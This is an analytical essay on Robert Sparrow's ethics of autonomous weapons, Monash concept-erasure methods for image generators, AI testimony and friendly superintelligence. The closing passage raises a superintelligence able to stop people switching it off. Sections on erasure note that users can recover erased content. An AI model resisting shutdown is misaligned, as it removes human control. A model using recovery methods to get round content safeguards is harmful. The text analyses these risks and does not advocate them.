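If a weapon cannot reliably recognise surrender, much depends on how long it operates after launch. A heavy torpedo may run for 40 minutes. If its target surrenders in that time, Sparrow considers the sinking a tragedy but not a war crime, because the person who fired could check the target before launch. He describes such a weapon as being on a "tight leash". A robot submarine that searches a wide area for any warship is on a "long leash", and no one checks whether the ship it finds has surrendered.

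A commander might accept responsibility for the small risk that the robot submarine will sink a surrendered ship. But a low average risk may not satisfy the duty owed to the particular people on board. Using the weapon might also come too close to an order to spare no one, which the laws of war forbid. Sparrow ends the paper undecided.

### The argument from respect

None of this rules out a weapon that reliably hunts only submerged submarines. Sparrow uses the philosopher Thomas Nagel's essay *War and Massacre* to explain what could still be wrong with such a weapon. Nagel argued that even in war, whatever one person intentionally does to another must be "aimed at him as a subject", so an attacker has to treat the enemy as a person. On this view, soldiers who ask whether someone is a civilian acknowledge that he may have a right not to be attacked. When an autonomous weapon selects a target,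 no person asks this question, and in a sense no one decides that the target should die.

One reply is that the robot is only a tool, so the relationship that matters is between the officer who launches it and the people it kills. The officer does not know who they will be, but the same is true of an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates or a soldier who lays a mine. Sparrow accepts this reply for at least some weapons, although he notes that the comparison might make people more uneasy about missiles and mines.

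Sparrow then argues that if the robot is the officer's means of killing, the means itself can be disrespectful. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead person no suffering, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt for his humanity. Sparrow thinks sending a robot to kill someone expresses a similar disrespect.

This also answers the claim that a missile kills in the same way whether a pilot or a computer fires it. An officer who launches an autonomous weapon does not fire the missile, so if she kills anyone, she does so by means of the robot. The claim depends on treating the robot as a platform, like an aircraft, and the missile as the weapon.

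Sparrow's comparison with corpses relies on convention, because both what counts as mutilating a corpse and what counts as respect depend on shared social understandings. He admits that this makes the case "much weaker than critics might prefer". His evidence that people find killer robots disrespectful is their hostility to the idea, including in a US opinion survey by Charli Carpenter.

### Public attitudes and the cadet survey

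People can oppose autonomous weapons without thinking they are disrespectful. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a survey experiment with a large sample of Americans, found that attitudes depended significantly on how error-prone people believed the weapons to be compared with human-operated systems. Opposition based on errors should fade as the weapons become more accurate. Sparrow's argument needs an objection that would remain even if the weapons never made a mistake.

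Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. People in all four countries responded similarly to information about targeting risks, but overall support for autonomous weapons was higher in China. This makes it harder to assume that every country shares the convention on which Sparrow relies, although the results do not show that the Chinese respondents had a different idea of respect.

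Existing weapons pose another difficulty for Sparrow's argument. The US Navy's CAPTOR mine, a tethered torpedo launcher, could attack a submarine when its sensors detected one. Sparrow wrote in 2015 that it should arguably count as an autonomous weapon. If so, he has to explain why using it was disrespectful to the enemy, or why the public's revulsion applies only to more complex machines.

Sparrow accepts that his argument "will eventually lapse" if people stop finding such weapons disturbing. Critics once condemned submarines too, and navies now use them routinely. But he suspects that familiarity with robots will make people more determined that machines should never kill. In *Interview with Robert Sparrow on Autonomous Weapon Systems and Respect in Warfare* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2016), he mentioned the public unease after police used a bomb-disposal robot to kill someone, even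 though a person had controlled the robot remotely.

Sparrow and the US Army War College's Paul Lushenko surveyed US cadets for *Artificial Intelligence and US Military Cadets' Attitudes about Future War* (2024). The survey covered arrangements that included "minotaur" warfare, in which AI directs human soldiers. Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke discussed the results in the US Army War College podcast episode *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*. Lushenko said cadets "can be trained to trust and support" minotaur warfare about as much as they already trust AI used for strategic decisions. In the episode, he gave no sample size or percentages and did not describe the training or how long its effects last.

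In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) cites the cadet study as evidence that members of the armed forces distinguish between AI on the battlefield and AI in strategic planning. He also reports a conjoint experiment from October 2023, in which officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges judged imaginary systems whose features varied. The officers trusted AI more when its purpose was not lethal, when it was more precise, when humans had some control and when there was international oversight.

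Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. A cadet could trust a weapon in this sense and still think that using it is disrespectful. Cadets are also unlikely to be representative of the public, whose shared understandings matter to Sparrow's argument. The survey does suggest that future officers' attitudes to machine command can change, and that armies may be able to change them deliberately.

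Sparrow warned on the podcast against deferring to people who have grown up with digital technology. Their familiarity might reflect wisdom, but it might also be a corruption in which "all the old fears were right, but people don't notice anymore". This warning is hard to reconcile with his 2016 argument. If convention determines what counts as respect, using killer robots is no longer disrespectful in a society that fully accepts them. To call that change a corruption, Sparrow needs an objection that does not depend on convention. Nagel's requirement might provide one, but Sparrow has accepted that an officer who uses a simple autonomous weapon may satisfy it.

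### The campaign for a ban

Sparrow supports a treaty that would prohibit the development and deployment of autonomous weapons as *mala in se*, or evils in themselves. Under just war theory, no one may use weapons in this category, whatever the military advantage. Poison gas is a traditional example. Sparrow finds it unsettling to put a weapon in this category by treaty, since it ought to be evil regardless of the law. But people have always disagreed about which weapons belong in it, and chemical weapons became unacceptable only after a period of moral argument. He thinks public revulsion is enough to justify seeking a ban now.

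The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which he helped to found, supports such a ban. In a working paper, ICRAC (2018) proposed that no weapon ever be allowed to attack people autonomously. Any other automatic response would have to meet a strict test of necessity, and the system would have to wait for a human decision if there was time. ICRAC acknowledged that the line is hard to draw and easy to cross, and that crossing it could bring a military advantage. It therefore called for strong measures to make states comply.

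In a 2012 article, *'Just say no' to drones*, Sparrow also called on engineers to refuse military funding for robotics. He told Ethics & International Affairs in 2016 that military programmes paid for the vast majority of advanced robotics research. A widespread refusal would therefore have mattered, but many engineers would have lost their funding, and armies could have turned to those who did not refuse.

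Opponents of a ban argue that existing law is enough. In *Out of the loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher judge these weapons by whether they comply with the law of armed conflict, which balances military necessity against humanity and has never required a fair fight. They also think the United States and its allies have a substantial interest in weapons that reduce the risk to their own forces. *Beyond the Ban*, by Lena Trabucco and Kevin Jon Heller, compares how well autonomous weapons and human soldiers can comply with the law, much as Arkin does. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) responds to the objections about distinction and surrender, and describes autonomous weapons as a step towards less brutal warfare, despite their limitations.

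Some opponents of a ban, including Arkin, call it premature because no one has yet seen how the weapons perform. Sparrow replies that he objects to any use of them, whatever their effects. This reply works only if his argument from respect succeeds.

Others expect a ban to fail, including Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, who subtitled an essay *Why a Ban Won't Work and How the Laws of War Can*. Sparrow leaves open whether states would sign a treaty, whether it would delay the weapons significantly and whether it would be worth the military sacrifice. The bans on poison gas have been fairly robust, but the early objections to submarines came to nothing.

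The case for a ban is strongest for weapons that hunt people in cities, where mistakes are likely and public revulsion is probably greatest. It is weaker for weapons that attack submarines or radar stations, because it then depends almost entirely on the argument from respect.

### Ukraine and the treaty talks in 2026

In August 2026 the New York Times reported that a fully autonomous Russian drone had killed three civilians in Ukraine that summer. Sparrow doubted that the drone was fully autonomous in a September interview for Jacobin, *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026). Its operators had launched it towards a petrol station, and it was designed to recognise propane tanks and crash into them. A person had chosen the type of target, the station and when to fire.

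Sparrow compared the drone with older weapons. The Israeli Harpy flies around an area until someone switches on an air defence radar, then crashes into it. An American anti-ship missile can pick the most valuable ship in a group. The new elements seemed to Sparrow to be Russia's use of such a drone, its widely available Nvidia chip and the reports of civilian deaths. He held that the people who chose the petrol station can answer for the attack, so it is not a clear case of a responsibility gap. He still expected armies to hand more and more targeting decisions to machines unless people acted together to stop it.

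Governments discuss autonomous weapons in a group of experts under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a legally binding treaty by 2026. Much of the debate concerns "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human judgement", but Lushenko wrote in January 2026 that there was little international consensus on either term and no broad support for adding them to humanitarian law. In September, Sparrow was still calling for a ban.

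## Trustworthy machine learning: methods, tests and objections

An image generator trained on billions of captioned pictures from the internet also learns to produce pictures its developers do not want, such as nudity or imitations of a living artist's style. Developers can filter the training data, but then they have to train the model again from scratch, which is expensive. They can also filter the finished pictures, but users can often get around the filter. A third option is concept erasure, which means retraining a generative model so that it no longer produces a chosen kind of content.

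Anh Bui, Trung Le, Dinh Phung and colleagues at Monash have developed two erasure methods with scientists from the Defence Science and Technology Group, part of Australia's Department of Defence. Erasing one concept tends to spoil the model's pictures of others that developers want to keep, and both methods address this side effect.

### How erasure works

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, guided by a text prompt. During training, researchers add noise to pictures, have the model predict the added noise and adjust the model to make its predictions more accurate. To generate an image, the trained model repeatedly predicts the noise and removes some of it until a picture appears. The prompt affects the prediction at every step, so "garbage truck" and "church" lead to different pictures from the same starting noise.

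To erase a concept, researchers keep the original model unchanged and retrain a copy. They train the copy to respond to the unwanted prompt by predicting the noise that the original would predict for a harmless one, often "a photo" or an empty prompt. If the erased concept is "garbage truck", a user who asks for one gets whatever the model draws for "a photo".

No single part of the model stores garbage trucks, however, so the retraining also changes numbers that the model uses for other things. In *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation*, Bui, Vuong and colleagues (2024) measured this damage by generating 200 images of each concept before and after an erasure. They used CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text, to score how well the images matched their prompts. Erasing "garbage truck" lowered the scores for pictures of boats, cars and buses,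 and erasing "nudity" lowered them for pictures of women, men and people in general.

The model's response to neutral prompts such as "a photo" hardly changed. Some earlier methods had tried to limit the damage by keeping this response steady, but it can stay intact while the pictures of buses get worse.

### Protecting the concepts most at risk

The group's first remedy, adversarial preservation (AP), finds the concept that the retraining is damaging most and protects it. Training tries to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

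$$L_{\text{AP}} = \max_{a \in R} \; \operatorname{mean}_{u \in U} \Big( \|N_{\text{new}}(u) - N_{\text{old}}(n)\|^2 + \lambda \, \|N_{\text{new}}(a) - N_{\text{old}}(a)\|^2 \Big)$$

The symbols mean:

- $N_{\text{old}}$ and $N_{\text{new}}$: the noise that the original model and the retrained copy predict for the prompt in brackets, given the same noisy image at the same step;
- $U$ and $u$: the set of unwanted concepts, and one concept from it;
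- $\operatorname{mean}$: the average over those concepts;
- $n$: a neutral prompt, such as "a photo";
- $R$ and $a$: all the remaining concepts, and the one among them that the retraining has changed most;
- $\|\cdot\|^2$: the squared distance between two predictions;
- $\lambda$: a positive number that sets how much protection counts against erasure.

Suppose the concept to erase is "garbage truck". Before each update, the algorithm finds the concept whose prediction has moved furthest from the original model's, say "bus". The first term of the loss pushes the edited copy's prediction for "garbage truck" towards the original's prediction for "a photo", and the second pulls the copy's prediction for "bus" back towards the original's. By the next update, "boat" may be the worst affected, in which case the second term protects "boat" instead. The group ran 1,000 such updates.

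Checking every concept before every update would take too long, so the algorithm adjusts weights over the whole vocabulary until a few concepts stand out. The group had also tried a less restricted search through the numbers that represent prompts, but it soon drifted from the truck to a plain background in the truck's colours.

### Choosing a better target

AP still maps every erased concept to the same neutral prompt. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models and Where to Find Them* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) examines whether another target would do less damage. The researchers chose 25 objects in five groups, including dogs and vehicles, generated 500 images of each and counted how many an image classifier could recognise.

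Erasing a concept mostly harmed the model's ability to draw similar things. When the team mapped "English springer", a breed of spaniel, to an empty prompt, the model became worse at drawing other dogs but mostly not at drawing vehicles or buildings. The exceptions were oboes and bell cotes (small shelters for church bells), which the model drew worse whatever the team erased. The original model had drawn these two recognisably only about 60 per cent of the time.

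The team then erased the same concept with seven different targets. A synonym did the least damage but erased the concept least effectively. Unrelated targets did about as much damage as an empty prompt. Closely related concepts, such as "moving van" or "school bus" for "garbage truck", worked best.

The second method, adaptive guided erasure (AGE), finds such a target automatically. It replaces both the neutral prompt and the protected concept with a single target, $t$, from a vocabulary of candidates, $V$:

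$$L_{\text{AGE}} = \operatorname{mean}_{u \in U} \; \max_{t \in V} \Big( \|N_{\text{new}}(u) - N_{\text{old}}(t)\|^2 + \lambda \, \|N_{\text{new}}(t) - N_{\text{old}}(t)\|^2 \Big)$$

The search looks for the target that makes the bracket largest. For "garbage truck", the synonym "waste collection vehicle" scores low on the first term because the model predicts almost the same noise for both phrases. "Church" scores low on the second term because erasing garbage trucks hardly affects churches. "Moving van" can score reasonably well on both terms. The retraining then trains the copy to respond to "garbage truck" as if the user had asked for a moving van, while still drawing moving vans properly.

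In practice, the target can be a blend of several concepts. The loss allows a very distant target if it scores high on the first term, so the result depends on the choice of $\lambda$. When the group erased "nudity", the search passed through "model", "drawing" and "toy".

### What the tests found

The group tested both methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly available image generator, and compared them with four earlier methods. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark for concept erasure, describes three of these. ESD maps the unwanted concept to a blank prompt. UCE edits the model's weights directly with a formula. MACE combines many small add-on modules to erase large numbers of concepts at once. The fourth, Concept Ablation (CA), maps the unwanted concept to a chosen replacement.

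In the main test, each method erased five kinds of object at once and had to preserve five others. The group repeated this with four different selections and had a classifier examine 500 images of each object. The table gives average percentages:

| Method | Erased object is not the classifier's top guess | Preserved object is the top guess | Preserved object is in the top five guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
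| Original model | 22.0 | 78.0 | 97.6 |
| ESD | 95.5 | 41.2 | 56.1 |
| UCE | 100 | 23.4 | 49.5 |
| CA | 98.4 | 44.2 | 66.5 |
| MACE | 99.3 | 47.4 | 72.8 |
| AP | 98.6 | 55.2 | 79.9 |
| AGE | 98.1 | 73.6 | 95.6 |

Every method removed nearly all the unwanted objects, but they differed greatly in what they preserved. AGE came close to the original model and was far ahead of AP. However, the ten objects include a church, a golf ball, a parachute and a French horn, which have little to do with one another. The group reports that erasing a concept does most of its damage to closely related concepts, and this test contains hardly any of those.

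For nudity, the group generated 4,703 images from prompts that tend to produce offensive content and ran a detector for exposed body parts on them. At its most sensitive setting, the detector flagged 16.7 per cent of the original model's images, 5.32 per cent of ESD's, 5.06 per cent of AGE's and 3.64 per cent of AP's. At a stricter setting, it flagged 1.53 per cent of AGE's images and 1.70 per cent of AP's. Bui and colleagues describe AGE's lead as consistent across settings, which these figures contradict. AGE did preserve the quality of ordinary images better.

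The results for artists' styles show the same trade-off. AP removed the unwanted styles more thoroughly, while AGE did less harm to the others.

### How the methods compare now

Other researchers have since supported the idea behind AGE. In *SELECT*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call AGE the closest earlier work to their own. They tried five types of target on ten concepts and also found that the best target is near the erased concept but clearly distinct from it, such as a different animal of the same general kind. They compared their method with AGE only through sample images, some of which showed AGE distorting objects, so the comparison does not establish which method is better overall.

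People can sometimes recover content that AGE has erased. *AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven methods for erasing nudity. AGE stayed closest to the original model's image quality, scoring 16.79 against the original's 16.7 (lower is better), but it was among the weakest at preventing recovery. None of the tests in the table above would have revealed this, because they used ordinary prompts.

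*Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) reports that methods designed to resist recovery of erased concepts generally do so better than other methods, but are much worse at preserving other concepts. AEGIS reduces this trade-off. It prevented recovery far more often than AGE and lost only a little image quality.

Newer image generators, which represent prompts differently from Stable Diffusion 1.4, are also a challenge for the Monash methods. *EraseAnything++* (2026) includes a test on one of these, FLUX.1. The unedited model produced 605 detectable exposed body parts over 4,703 prompts. A method labelled EAP, which matches the description of AP, reduced this to 386, EraseAnything++ to 182, and UCE to 173, though UCE badly damaged image quality. FLUX.1's representation of a prompt is about 18 times larger than Stable Diffusion 1.4's, so AP's repeated search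 for vulnerable concepts takes a great deal of computation.

George, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *TILDE*, question whether erasing a concept requires a replacement for it. Their method avoids choosing one by making pictures of the unwanted concept less likely while leaving the relative chances of all other pictures unchanged. If a prompt for a street scene produced buses twice as often as bicycles, it should still do so after garbage trucks are erased.

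George and colleagues compared eleven methods but not AP or AGE, so their figures don't show how TILDE ranks against the Monash work. But they show how much rankings depend on the test. MACE preserved more than the other earlier methods in the Monash object test. In the TILDE test on artistic styles, it removed the unwanted styles completely but produced only 3 per cent of the related images correctly.

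AGE is therefore still a good choice for preventing accidental nudity or copying without harming ordinary pictures, but a poor one against someone determined to recover the erased content. The finding that damage is local has held up better than either method, because later researchers have reached the same conclusion in other ways.

### Defence funding

Bui announced in 2024 that the Department of Defence would fund a three-year extension of the group's Trustworthy Machine Learning project. The extension would study trustworthy generative models, including their safety, robustness and alignment (making a model behave as people intend). Bui called it the IT faculty's first major grant for generative AI.

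The acknowledgements in both erasure papers list support from the Defence Science and Technology Group and the Department of Defence, through the Next Generation Technology Fund and the Advanced Strategic Capabilities Accelerator. This confirms that Defence paid for the work, although the acknowledgements do not name the three-year project. The papers discuss only civilian uses, such as preventing harmful images and copyright infringement. Sparrow's call for engineers to refuse military funding was about robotics, so it does not clearly apply here.

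### What AI practitioners know about ethics

Methods like these help only if AI developers recognise the problems the methods address. Aastha Pant, Rashina Hoda and colleagues at Monash surveyed 100 AI practitioners for *Ethics in the Age of AI* (2023). Most reported reasonable familiarity with AI ethics, mainly because of rules and policies at work. Privacy and security was the principle most of them knew about. They rated formal education only somewhat helpful in preparing them to apply ethics to their work.

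The survey measured what practitioners said about themselves, and being familiar with a principle does not mean they apply it. A sample of 100 is also too small to represent the profession worldwide. But if most practitioners learn about ethics from their employers' policies, those at companies without such policies may learn much less.

### Whether a machine can vouch for what it says

Even if a model is safe and accurate, people may not be able to trust it in the way they trust one another. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) extend the responsibility gap from actions to beliefs. They argue that if no one can hold a machine responsible for its actions, no one can hold it responsible for what it says.

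Sparrow and Flenady draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something means taking on a commitment. A pharmacist who says that two drugs are safe together can be asked for her reasons, and has done something wrong if she spoke carelessly. The customer is entitled to rely on her claim partly because she is willing to answer for it. A chatbot can produce the same sentence but cannot answer for it in this way. They conclude that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief or an action only if one or more people accept responsibility for those assertions.

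Petruzella (2026) replies in *The Inconsistency Critique* that people already check AI outputs for truth, challenge them, accept corrections from them and cite them as sources. He argues that it is inconsistent to treat AI outputs as testimony in so many areas and then dismiss whatever AI systems report about their own inner states. Cummins (2026), in *Can Machines Testify?*, argues that the usual accounts of testimony assume a human or living speaker but don't need to. However, Petruzella's observation shows only how people treat AI outputs, and they may be mistaken to treat them that way. Cummins's argument does not show that accounts of testimony can also drop the assumption that speakers are responsible for what they say.

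A better reply is that a statement can justify a belief without being testimony. A barometer reading is not testimony, but someone who has seen the barometer predict rain correctly for years has good reason to take an umbrella when it next indicates rain. Similarly, a doctor who has checked a diagnostic system against hundreds of known cases has evidence that its next answer is probably right.

Sparrow and Flenady could accept this, because the doctor has taken responsibility for relying on the system. Their condition is then much easier to meet than it first appears, since the developer doesn't have to vouch for anything. It remains a serious problem for people who cannot check the system's record. A patient who asks a chatbot about a rare drug, for example, has relied on a claim that no one made if the answer is wrong and no company takes responsibility for it.

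### Whether a friendly superintelligence would dominate people

Sparrow's other objection applies even to a machine that is always right and kind. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if people were lucky, superintelligent computers "might decide to keep us as pets". Many researchers who worry about such machines hope to make them friendly, so that they would act in humanity's interests. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that even a friendly superintelligence would be a disaster.

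Sparrow relies on Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, on which people can be unfree even if no one interferes with them. A slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes is still a slave, because the master could change his mind. Freedom requires that no one has this kind of power over another person. Sparrow argues that a superintelligence would dominate people as long as it could interfere in their choices without regard to their interests. Even if it were kind, they would be unfree, like well-treated pets.

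One objection is that the argument would also imply that God's existence makes everyone unfree, however good God is, because an all-powerful God could interfere in anyone's choices. Many believers would reject that conclusion, or say that this loss of freedom is not bad. Sparrow could answer that believers often hold that God could not act wrongly, whereas engineers could hardly guarantee the same of a machine. He could also answer that people can choose whether to build a superintelligence but not whether God exists.

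The more promising reply comes from Pettit's own theory. A government has great power over its citizens, but it need not dominate them if they control how it uses that power. Similarly, a superintelligence that people could overrule or switch off would not dominate them. Anyone who gives this reply must accept Sparrow's claim that benevolence alone is not enough. The reply also depends on people being able to keep control of a machine far more intelligent than they are. A machine that could prevent them from switching it off would still dominate them, even if it never used that power.
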